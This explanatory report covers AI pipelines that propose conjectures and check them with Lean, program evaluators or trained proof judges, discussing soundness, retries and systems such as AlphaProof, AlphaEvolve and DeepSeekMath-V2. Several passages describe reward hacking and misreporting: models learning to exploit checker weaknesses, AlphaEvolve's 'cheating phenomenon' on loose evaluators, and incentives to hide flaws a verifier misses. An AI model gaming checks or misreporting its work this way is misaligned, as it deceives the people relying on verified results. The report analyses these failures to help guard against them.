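# How AI systems that generate their own conjectures can check and select their claims

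## What these pipelines do and when a claim counts as established

Some AI systems propose their own claims, try to prove or test them, and build on the ones they accept. This report calls such a system a pipeline, and it can consist of one or more AI models and tools. A claim might be a statement about whole numbers or a guess about what a gene does in yeast, and it is a conjecture until something establishes it. The pipeline's generator proposes claims, and its checker accepts or rejects them. The checker can be a program, a second model, a person or a laboratory experiment.

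*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces AI systems that generate their own conjectures back to programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO, which generated concepts and conjectures in the 1970s and 1980s. A later system, Adam, was a robot that represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and used the data to revise the probability of each hypothesis. Many recent pipelines generate conjectures with a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write more of it. These models produce conjectures and proofs easily and fluently, but some wrong ones read just as well as right ones, so the pipelines depend heavily on their checkers.

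### The loop, with one conjecture in it

A generator might compute n³ − n for n = 1 to 5 and get 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. These are all multiples of 3, so it outputs the conjecture that n³ − n is a multiple of 3 for every whole number n. So far, only five examples support this conjecture.

Next, the pipeline tries to prove or disprove the conjecture. It can compute more values to look for a counterexample. One counterexample would disprove the conjecture, but a million values that fit would not prove it. It can also attempt a proof. A short one uses the fact that n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), and one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. The checker then examines the attempt. One such checker is Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. To use it, a person or program must first translate the argument into Lean, which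 is called formalization.

A productive generator may yield thousands of accepted statements, most of them dull, so the pipeline also needs a rule for selecting which to keep. The selected statements go into a library that later rounds can use, or into the model's training data.

On the second pass, the generator tries to generalize the stored result. Since n⁵ − n is always a multiple of 5 and n⁷ − n is always a multiple of 7, it proposes that nᵏ − n is a multiple of k for every odd k above 1. The claim passes tests at k = 3, 5 and 7 but fails at k = 9, because 2⁹ − 2 = 510 is not a multiple of 9. A pipeline that stopped testing at 7 would have stored a false claim. Replacing "odd" with "prime" makes the claim true, and the result is Fermat's little theorem, which dates from the seventeenth century.

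*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) describes a working pipeline of this kind, the Conjecturing-Proving Loop. A language model writes conjectures in Lean's language, and its prompt states that they need not be true. Lean rejects malformed conjectures and any that follow directly from a theorem it already has. The model then gets up to 16 attempts to prove each remaining conjecture, with Lean's error message after each failure. Proved conjectures and their proofs are added to the library, which the model reads before the next round. The model itself never changes, but it has more worked examples to read as the library grows.

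A conjecture can survive a pipeline's checks without having been proved. *AutoGraphForge* (2026) presents a pipeline that proposes conjectures about graphs (networks of points and links), searches for counterexamples and filters out known results. Thousands of its conjectures passed these stages before any went to the proving stage, so at that point they were only conjectures that nobody had yet refuted.

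The other way to reuse results is to train on them, often by reinforcement learning. A language model produces many answers, a checker gives each one a score called the reward (say 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers with a high reward become more likely. The algorithm uses only the score, so it reinforces a wrong proof that the checker accepts just as it would a correct one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, warn that a model may therefore learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of solving the task. They see a related problem in a simpler method, where developers sample many answers and train a model to imitate the accepted ones, because every wrong answer that passes enters the training data as a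 correct example. Some pipelines also train on their own conjectures. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse a setup in which one agent invents theorems as a curriculum and another learns to prove them.

### Five things a check may or may not cover

A claim may be announced as "established" because Lean accepted it, because it passed every test, or because an expert confirmed it. These checks cover different things, and at least five properties are worth distinguishing.

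The simplest standard is that the statement is true. The claim about n³ − n is true, while the one about odd k is false. A conjecture can be true for centuries before anyone proves it.

A true statement can be given an invalid proof. The claim about n³ − n is true, for example, but computing the first thousand values and assuming the pattern continues does not prove it. A valid proof guarantees that a statement is true, given the axioms it starts from, but only the exact statement it proves.

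The third property is that the formal statement means what the prose says. If the formal version says "for some n" instead of "for every n", Lean will accept a one-line proof, since n = 1 gives 0. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) offers a definition that catches this. A formal proof, or any other checked object, counts as faithful only if it and the prose concern the same things, start from the same assumptions and reach the same conclusion, including the numbers, with each "for every" and "there is" in its original place. Whatever the claim names must also exist and be properly defined. The mismatch can be very small. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The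 lines compile and look right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the formal statement is false. Such an error tends to surface because no proof of the statement will pass. A formal statement that is too weak is worse, because the pipeline can prove it and then record it as the stronger claim.

A result can have all three of these properties and still not be new. Kasaura and colleagues' pipeline counts a conjecture as new if one Lean command fails to derive it from the available theorems, so "new" there means new to the library. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) combines several such filters to judge novelty, but as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, absence from a formal collection does not generally show that a result is new. Most mathematics is in papers and books that nobody has formalized. The Decoder reported a similar caution from the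 mathematician Terence Tao, who tracks AI work on Paul Erdős's problems. More than once, an AI "solved" a problem listed as open and someone then found that the solution had already been published.

Last, the result may not matter. That 1,000,003³ − 1,000,003 is a multiple of 3 is true, easy to prove, easy to formalize, and quite possibly never written down before, but it is of no interest. Tao also notes that Erdős's problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that some stayed open for decades mainly because nobody seriously tried them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, all experienced with Lean, say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it, particularly when the theorem was never in doubt.

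A proof checker verifies the second property, and through it the truth of the formal statement, but not the other properties. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) similarly distinguishes valid derivation, faithful representation and significance. It argues that making the first almost effortless to check does not reduce the total work, because the work shifts to the other two, where the number of qualified readers limits progress.

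Calling a claim "established" is therefore of little use without naming the check. Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides whether a proof is valid, can establish the formal statement about n³ − n. Computing a million values establishes the claim only for those values. Similarly, Lu (2026) argues in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a program that passes a finite set of tests has met the condition those tests set, which may fall well short of being correct.

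### Soundness and the two ways to be wrong

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim of the kind it checks. In Lu's formulation, if the checker accepts an answer to a task, then that answer is correct for that task. Soundness for one kind of claim does not extend to others. For example, a program that tries k = 3, 5 and 7 can be sound for those three values but cannot establish a claim about all odd numbers. Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound.

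False acceptance means accepting a false claim or an invalid proof, and false rejection means rejecting a true claim or a valid proof. A proof checker that rejects an invalid proof of a true statement makes neither error, and the statement remains a conjecture.

A false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. After a false rejection, the generator can usually try again. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a pipeline for olympiad problems in which trained models judge the proofs. A correct proof that the judges reject typically stays among the candidates for further work, so the error mostly causes delay. But a false acceptance can affect later proofs that rely on the claim. If the claim about odd k had entered the library, a later proof could cite it to conclude that 510 is a multiple of 9, although arithmetic shows that it is not. In ordinary logic, any statement can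 be derived from a contradiction, so a single false entry in the library is enough to spoil proofs that are otherwise valid.

### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 conjectures, of which 50 are true, and the checker accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It accepts 45 of the 50 true claims and about 48 of the 950 false ones, so about half of the claims it accepts are false.

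The general formula appears in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in software. Let π be the share of proposals that are true, v the rate at which the checker accepts true ones and f the rate at which it accepts false ones. Then the share of accepted claims that are true is

πv / (πv + (1 − π)f).

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the same fact in odds, which are easier to work with mentally. Each "accept" verdict multiplies the odds that a claim is true by v/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 19, the checker multiplies them by 18, and they end at 18 to 19, just under even. If the same checker is paired with a generator whose proposals are true half the time, about 95% of accepted claims are true. The reliability of a library therefore depends as much on what the generator proposes as on the checker's error rates.

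Pipelines also retry rejected claims. If each rejected claim can be resubmitted until it has had ten verdicts in all, and the verdicts are independent, a false claim fails all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Roughly 40% of the 950 false claims, or 381, are therefore accepted, along with practically all 50 true ones. Compared with a single verdict, allowing nine retries adds five true claims and more than 330 false ones. Requiring verdicts to agree has the opposite effect, as the last row of this table shows.

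| Rule for acceptance | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per claim | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| Any one of ten verdicts is enough | 50 | about 381 | 12% |
| Two verdicts, and both must accept | about 41 | about 2 | 94% |

Retries do so much damage because the checker accepts nearly all the true claims in the first round, so almost all the claims retried after that are false. Stroebl and colleagues describe a similar effect in programming. A generator solves the easy problems within a few attempts and spends its later attempts on hard problems, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a checker accepts some false claims, enough searching will find them. A generator that learns from its rejections can produce worse results than the table shows, because its later attempts are no longer random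 draws and can concentrate on the kinds of false claims the checker accepts. For a guarantee, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* therefore requires the rate of false acceptance to stay low as the generator adapts, not just on average over a fixed set of examples.

More searching leaves the share of true claims at 49% if the generator keeps drawing new conjectures from the same source and each gets one verdict. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the corresponding result for a single task with independent candidates, where the chance of ending up with a correct answer rises to a ceiling equal to the checker's precision on that task. The table also assumes that repeated verdicts are independent, but a checker that is fooled by an argument once will tend to be fooled by it again. To the extent that this happens, the table overstates both the harm from retries and the benefit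 of second opinions. A sound checker, with f at zero, never accepts a false claim, however many times it is resubmitted.

### Who should decide

Researchers disagree about which kind of checker should make the final decision. One view accepts only a sound external checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view, arguing that a discovery is trustworthy exactly when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, decides what counts. Others think trained models can judge reasoning well enough to be useful far beyond formal proof, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) argues that their verdicts improve with finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria. A third view leaves the decision to outside experts and experiments. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) leans toward this view. It treats formal checking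 as one layer of confidence and argues that human reconstruction, independent reuse and public correction add more.

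## The view that only a sound external checker can establish a claim

The case for this view starts with a checker that never accepts a false claim. Every claim it accepts is true, however few of the generator's proposals are. A generator that is right once in a million attempts needs far more computation than one that is right half the time, but the accepted results are equally reliable. Developers can therefore let the generator guess wildly, as long as they keep only the claims that pass the check.

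Soundness matters more as results build on one another. Suppose a new theorem relies on twenty earlier results, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a sound checker has verified every result, the chance is 100% however many there are, so a pipeline can keep building on its results for as many rounds as its developers can pay for.

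None of this depends on how well language models reason, though a better generator makes the pipeline faster and lets it reach harder claims.

### A generator that guesses and critics that check

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues made an early version of this argument for language models in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Their best-known claim is that these models cannot plan or check their own plans, but they also proposed a design, LLM-Modulo, in which these limitations would not matter much.

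A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and a solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocks World, for example, an arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In LLM-Modulo, a language model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether anything is on top of the block the arm is about to lift. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess matters like style. The critics' feedback goes into the next prompt, the model writes another plan, and the loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan. People stay out of this inner loop, partly because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer.

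The accepted plans are as sound as the hard critics, but the model must eventually generate a valid plan for them to accept. In results that Kambhampati and colleagues report, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of Blocks World problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a program that checks plans, it solved 82%. When the names of the actions and objects were disguised, it solved only about 10% with the same feedback. VAL was just as sound on these problems, but GPT-4 rarely produced a valid plan.

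These scores come from 2023 and 2024 models and don't show how well current ones perform. The argument for the design depends less on which models were tested, since it applies to any generator. One weak point is the formal description of what each action requires and changes. VAL checks plans against this description, and Kambhampati and colleagues let language models help write it. If the description omits that the arm can hold only one block, VAL will accept plans that a real arm cannot carry out. Human experts review the description once for each domain and are supposed to catch such omissions, so the guarantee depends partly on them.

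### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can serve as the hard critic. Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. Programmers use types to keep different kinds of values apart. The number 5 has the type "whole number", and a function that measures the length of a text has the type "text to whole number". In Lean, "if P and Q, then Q and P" is also a type. An object of that type is a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, so the function only has to swap them.

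Lean's kernel checks the finished proof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call a proof term in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The kernel confirms that each piece of the term has the type that Lean's rules require. If the whole term has the type that corresponds to the statement, it is a valid proof of that statement.

People and language models usually write tactics, which are small programs that act on the current hypotheses and goals. The tactics assemble a proof term as they run, so hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. In a proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 3, one tactic might split the problem into three cases by the remainder when n is divided by 3, and another might finish each case by arithmetic.

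The kernel can be small because it only checks proofs and doesn't have to find them. Finding the factors of a huge number takes elaborate software, but multiplying them is enough to check the answer. Similarly, tactics need search and rules of thumb, which can require a lot of code, while the kernel needs only the fixed rules of Lean's logic. If a tactic has a bug or a language model writes nonsense, the worst outcome is a term that the kernel rejects. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the software that produced the proof. Kernels can have bugs too, but a small one is easier to inspect and easier for someone else to reimplement as a second check.

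Developers also have to make sure the kernel checked a complete proof. Lean lets users leave a gap with a placeholder or add an axiom that makes the proof trivial. AlphaProof, the theorem prover that Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, uses such a private axiom during its search to close goals it is not currently working on. Every finished proof therefore goes through a separate final check. The standard Lean program reads the full statement and proof from a file, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

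### A prover that trains on its own conjectures

The usual way to train a prover with such a checker is expert iteration. The model attempts a fixed list of statements, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and then tries the list again. Progress stalls once the remaining statements are too hard, because failed attempts produce no proofs to train on. Dong and Ma (2025) note in *STP* that 98.5% of the computing effort in an earlier team's run produced no proof. Their system, Self-play Theorem Prover, generates new statements that are just within its reach. A single language model acts as both conjecturer and prover.

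1. The conjecturer receives a seed theorem, a proof of it that Lean has already accepted, and a lemma (an auxiliary result) that the proof uses. It then writes a related conjecture. One seed was 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and the resulting conjecture was (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n from 1 up.
2. The prover writes 32 proofs for each conjecture, and 32 for each statement in the original dataset that it has not yet proved.
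3. Lean accepts or rejects each proof.
4. The prover trains on the accepted proofs, leaving out statements that it already proves at least half the time. Shorter proofs get more weight, and so do proofs that Lean checks quickly.
5. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that the prover could only just prove. Lean must have accepted at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them, which means between one and eight out of 32.

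The prover and the conjecturer are rewarded differently, but both rewards depend on whether Lean accepts a proof. Lean rejects a wrong proof however convincing it is, so the prover gets no reward for it. A false conjecture has no proof, so the conjecturer gets no reward for proposing one.

A conjecture must also pass filters that don't test whether it is true. Its proof has to use the lemma from the prompt, which keeps the conjecture related to its seed. Dong and Ma also divide the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and discard the fifth with the lowest ratios. This discourages long, convoluted statements that are hard only because they are messy. Finally, they give more weight to conjectures that resemble the dataset's unproved statements, because otherwise the conjecturer could end up producing conjectures on only one topic.

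The filters are imperfect. A sound checker keeps false statements out of the training data, but it does not ensure that the remaining ones are interesting. One conjecture that got through the filters is that the remainder when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1 is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is true, and Lean accepted a proof of it, but Dong and Ma concede that it is unusual and not tight.

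Over 48 rounds the system generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. By the end it had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result by expert iteration. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since the earlier team used a different model. Dong and Ma ran a fairer test in Isabelle, another proof assistant, where they continued training from several snapshots of their own model, using either self-play or expert iteration. From each snapshot, self-play proved more statements for the same number of attempts. The reason is fairly clear from one snapshot, where only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining dataset statements succeeded, while the model could prove at least 47% of the conjectures it generated.

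LeanWorkbook is also training data, so the 28.5% does not measure performance on unseen problems. On miniF2F, a separate set of high-school competition problems, the final model solved 65.0% with up to 3,200 attempts per problem. Including the invented conjectures in the final round of training added only two or three percentage points on miniF2F and on a college-level set. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and found that 13 could not be proved, often because the original problem lacked an assumption. They estimate that the best possible score on LeanWorkbook is between 39% and 69%.

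Newer provers have far surpassed these results. Hubert and colleagues list a score of 88.9% on miniF2F for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and AlphaProof reached 99.6% on a corrected version of the test. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, the 2025 system Self-play Theorem Prover solved 8 of 644, while AlphaProof solved 56.1% of a held-out portion. Self-play Theorem Prover's design is still worth knowing, particularly its use of one sound verdict to reward both proposing and proving.

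### Verified programs, worked examples and variants

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to train a model to write programs. A proposer writes a formal specification, which states what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. A solver then writes the program in the Rust language, together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool named Verus checks the proof. If Verus accepts the proof, the program meets its specification on every permitted input, not just a list of test cases.

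Verus is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes rejects a correct program. Some reinforcement learning algorithms make rejected answers less likely, which would penalize the model for correct programs that Verus failed to verify. Wilf and colleagues therefore train only on accepted solutions, so a false rejection merely wastes an attempt.

They also ran the experiment most needed to test this view, switching off the check and training on every solution the model wrote. The table gives the share of problems each trained model solved at its first attempt. All three versions started from the Dafny2Verus problem set, and the other two sets were new to them.

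| What the model trained on | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and invented problems, accepted solutions only | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Original and invented problems, all solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Original problems alone, accepted solutions only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

Without the check, scores fell by about half. They were then close to those of a model that never saw an invented problem, and lower than that model's on HumanEval. So in this setting, inventing problems helped only when something filtered the solutions. Other changes to the system lowered scores much less, on average by 5.6% without the difficulty labels that guide the proposer and by 10.6% with a fixed set of examples in its prompt.

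The experiment only compares a sound check with no check, though, so it does not show how much of the gain would remain with ordinary tests or a good trained judge as the filter. People who prefer trained judges would want to know that.

In Kasaura and colleagues' Conjecturing-Proving Loop, the model reads its proved theorems instead of training on them. The experiments used three obscure notions from topology, with the names removed so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about them. The target was a known theorem about one of them, that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. The loop found and proved it in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop, in which the model writes a statement and its proof together, produced about three times as many theorems but never found the target.

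Their explanation is that repeated attempts help more with harder theorems. Suppose the model can prove an easy conjecture in half of its attempts and a hard one in 5%. With one attempt at each, it proves the easy one ten times as often. With sixteen attempts at each, its chance of success is nearly 100% for the easy one and about 56% for the hard one, a ratio of less than two to one. Because Lean is sound, the extra attempts do not increase the risk of accepting an invalid proof.

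The library also helped the model prove the target theorem. When given the theorems that had accumulated before the target appeared, the model proved it again in 7 of 80 attempts, compared with 0 of 80 without them. The published proof cites none of them, so they seem to have served as worked examples of proof technique.

When Kasaura and colleagues asked o3, the OpenAI model inside the pipeline, to prove the same theorem in English, it answered in all 16 attempts that the theorem was false. This clearly illustrates the view, since the model still produced a valid proof of a claim it consistently misjudged. The pipeline does let the model abandon a conjecture it considers unprovable, so bad judgment can make the pipeline miss a true theorem but not accept a false one.

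AlphaProof also uses invented statements to prepare for one particular problem. When ordinary search fails, Google's language model Gemini writes variants of the target in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then trains on these and on the target itself, trying to prove or disprove each one. At this stage the variants only have to be well-formed. Nobody needs to know which are true, because disproving a false variant gives as good a training example as proving a true one.

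At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of this training for each. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions…"), Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them, and the correct ones remained for full proof attempts. On a larger collection of past Olympiad problems, a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips solved 43.7%, and training on variants raised this to 58.3%. The training used 500 chip-days per problem, a thousand times as much computing as the search, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computing rather than the variants.

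### Programs that score constructions

A proof assistant is only one kind of sound checker. For some claims, an ordinary program can check the evidence completely. For example, a recipe for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of numbers shows that 48 are enough, and a program can verify the recipe by expanding the algebra. Applying Strassen's classic method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, found a recipe with 48, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across 54 matrix sizes, it matched the best known result in 38 and improved on it in 14.

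The approach goes back to FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A language model writes variations on a stored program, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best become the starting points for further variations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works the same way on a larger scale. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch handled 10 or 20, and it typically needs thousands of model outputs, where FunSearch used millions.

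In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several. In a typical problem, the goal is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four links. For such a task, AlphaEvolve usually evolves a search program, runs it for a fixed time (say 100 seconds), and scores the best network the program finds. The evaluator only has to count the links and check for triangles and four-link loops, so nobody needs to understand or trust the search program to score its result.

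Such a check establishes that a network with that many links exists, but it doesn't rule out a better one. Georgiev and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve is a tool for finding good examples. Proving a bound on all possible examples is a different kind of task.

General formulas also need more than an evaluator. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite spaces built from a prime number. The evaluator scored each construction on many primes, but it was still a conjecture that the construction worked for all the others. A second system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof that gave an exact formula for the size of the sets, and the researchers compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. For one three-dimensional construction, AlphaProof turned this proof into a complete Lean proof. In four dimensions, the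 proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not formalize, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

An evaluator is sound only for the property that its code tests, and search can exploit any difference between that property and the intended one. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass, and it may well score higher than any valid solution. Georgiev and colleagues call this problem a "cheating phenomenon". They encountered it with evaluators that checked a global condition, such as positivity, only at separate points, and with evaluators that relied on cheap language models. Formal specifications can be too loose as well. If a specification for a sorting program requires only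 that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

A similar problem arises with real data. *CVEvolve* (2026), on finding algorithms to process scientific data, warns that search guided by a score can over-optimize for the development data unless there are separate held-out tests. The defence in all these cases is a stricter evaluator, or at least a stricter final check on the winning candidates. Developers who hold the sound-checker view can reasonably answer that these evaluators were never sound for the intended claim. That is true, but part of the difficulty then becomes deciding what the evaluator should test.

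### What the view gives up

Most subjects have no sound checker. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack evaluators that are cheap, clear and reliable. Even where good validators exist, one field's cannot replace another's, as *EPOCH* (2026) observes, so each new field needs its own. Some areas are poorly covered even within mathematics. Lean's main library was so poorly suited to Olympiad geometry that DeepMind gave the geometry problem to a different system, AlphaGeometry 2.

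Formalization takes a lot of work. For AlphaProof, experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand to start training a translation model, which eventually turned about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. This translation took roughly 100,000 chip-days, compared with about 80,000 for the prover's main training. Even so, the translation process correctly translated only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems on the first attempt, and only a third of those in combinatorics. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because any well-formed statement can serve as an exercise. They matter much more for an announced result, and experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

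Checking also takes time. Before Dong and Ma gave extra weight to proofs that Lean checks quickly, checking took about twice as long as writing the proofs.

Writing an evaluator for AlphaEvolve can be much quicker. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. These accounts are compatible, because a first version can be written in an afternoon, but people notice its loopholes only after the search has found them.

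The last drawback is that many true claims stay conjectures. Some may have no proof from the accepted axioms, since Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Far more often, a proof exists but the prover fails to find it. Of the 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements that Dong and Ma examined, 7 were provable. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems at the 2024 Olympiad, although some contestants solved them within the few hours allowed.

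## The view that trained models can judge reasoning well enough

Researchers who favour trained judges think a language model can learn to check proofs as a referee does, well enough to decide which claims a pipeline keeps. Mathematicians have relied for centuries on proofs that no computer had checked. A referee reads the argument, looks for a step that doesn't follow, and recommends publication if they find none. Referees miss errors, sometimes serious ones, but the literature they have filtered is reliable enough for other mathematicians to build on.

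The main appeal of trained judges is that they can evaluate arguments written in ordinary language, as nearly all reasoning is, both in mathematics and outside it. A proof checker can check an argument only after someone has formalized it, which takes a lot of work, and AlphaProof's translation process often made mistakes even on Olympiad statements. A trained judge can also detect that a proof answers the wrong question, which Lean's kernel cannot do because its input doesn't include the original question.

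Final answers are easier to check, since a program can compare a number with an answer key. But Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through bad logic, and that many theorems have no number to compare. They found that models trained on final answers often called wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious.

Supporters of training a judge argue that a mathematician can find a mistake in a proof without already having a correct one, which is essential for open problems. A proof is also more likely to be valid if a long search finds no mistakes than if it has only had one quick reading. If a model can learn to search for mistakes, developers can make its verdicts more reliable by having it search more.

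### Training a model to score proofs

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof. They had an earlier DeepSeek model write the proofs and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the proofs. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

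They then trained a verifier on these scores by reinforcement learning. The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no model solution. It writes an analysis listing any problems it finds, and ends with a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

or zero if the analysis is not in the required format. So a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns half the reward, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

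The scoring rules also require writers to prove any result they cite from a paper. That suits contests, where a solution can normally be self-contained. Research proofs rely on other people's theorems, so a judge of research also has to check whether the cited theorem exists and establishes what the proof needs.

### A second model to check the criticisms

A verifier can get the full reward without finding the real error in a proof. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its induction step fails. A verifier that gives 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the first line still gets the full reward, although its criticism is useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

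Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce their grades. An analysis gets 0 if every defect it reports is imaginary, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real, the verifier's score fits them and the analysis is accurately worded. They multiply the verifier's reward by this grade, so the verifier gets no reward for a correct score backed only by imaginary defects.

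After this training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so some of the rise may come from learning what the meta-verifier grades highly.

The meta-verifier's job is also deliberately narrow. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no defects as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so it guards against invented faults but not overlooked ones. Only the comparison with the proof's known score penalizes the verifier for overlooking a fault, so the source of those scores matters a great deal.

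### Paying the generator to admit its mistakes

With a verifier in place, Shao and colleagues could train a generator by using the verifier's score as the reward for each proof. They also wanted the generator to find its own mistakes before submitting a proof. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws.

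They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of that proof in the verifier's format, ending with a score. The verifier's score for the proof has a weight of 0.76 in the total reward. The self-analysis has the other 0.24, and its score is the meta-verifier's grade multiplied by a measure of how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's. The table gives examples, assuming the format is correct and the meta-verifier gives the self-analysis full marks.

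| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw it cannot fix than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing the flaw. These incentives are sensible as long as the verifier is right. But if the verifier misses a fatal error in the proof, a generator that reports the error receives a reward of 0.76, while one that overlooks it receives 1.00. The reward therefore trains the generator to report flaws the verifier can detect, and slightly discourages it from reporting any others.

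### Labelling new proofs by repeated verification

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler. The verifier needs training examples that contain these new mistakes, but experts take longer and longer to label them. Shao and colleagues first saved time by having the verifier analyse each proof several times and giving the experts its list of suspected problems to review. They then automated the review as well:

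1. The verifier writes a number of independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines each analysis that reports a problem, several times over. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these examinations confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis turns up a confirmed problem, the label is 1. Proofs that fit neither case are thrown away or sent to experts.

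Repeating the analysis helps because a flaw only has to be caught a few times. If each analysis has a 20% chance of spotting a particular mistake, and one confirmed report is enough to mark the proof down, sixteen independent analyses have a 97% chance of catching it. The procedure also relies on checking a reported problem being easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues add that models learn to check reported problems from fewer examples than they need to learn to find them.

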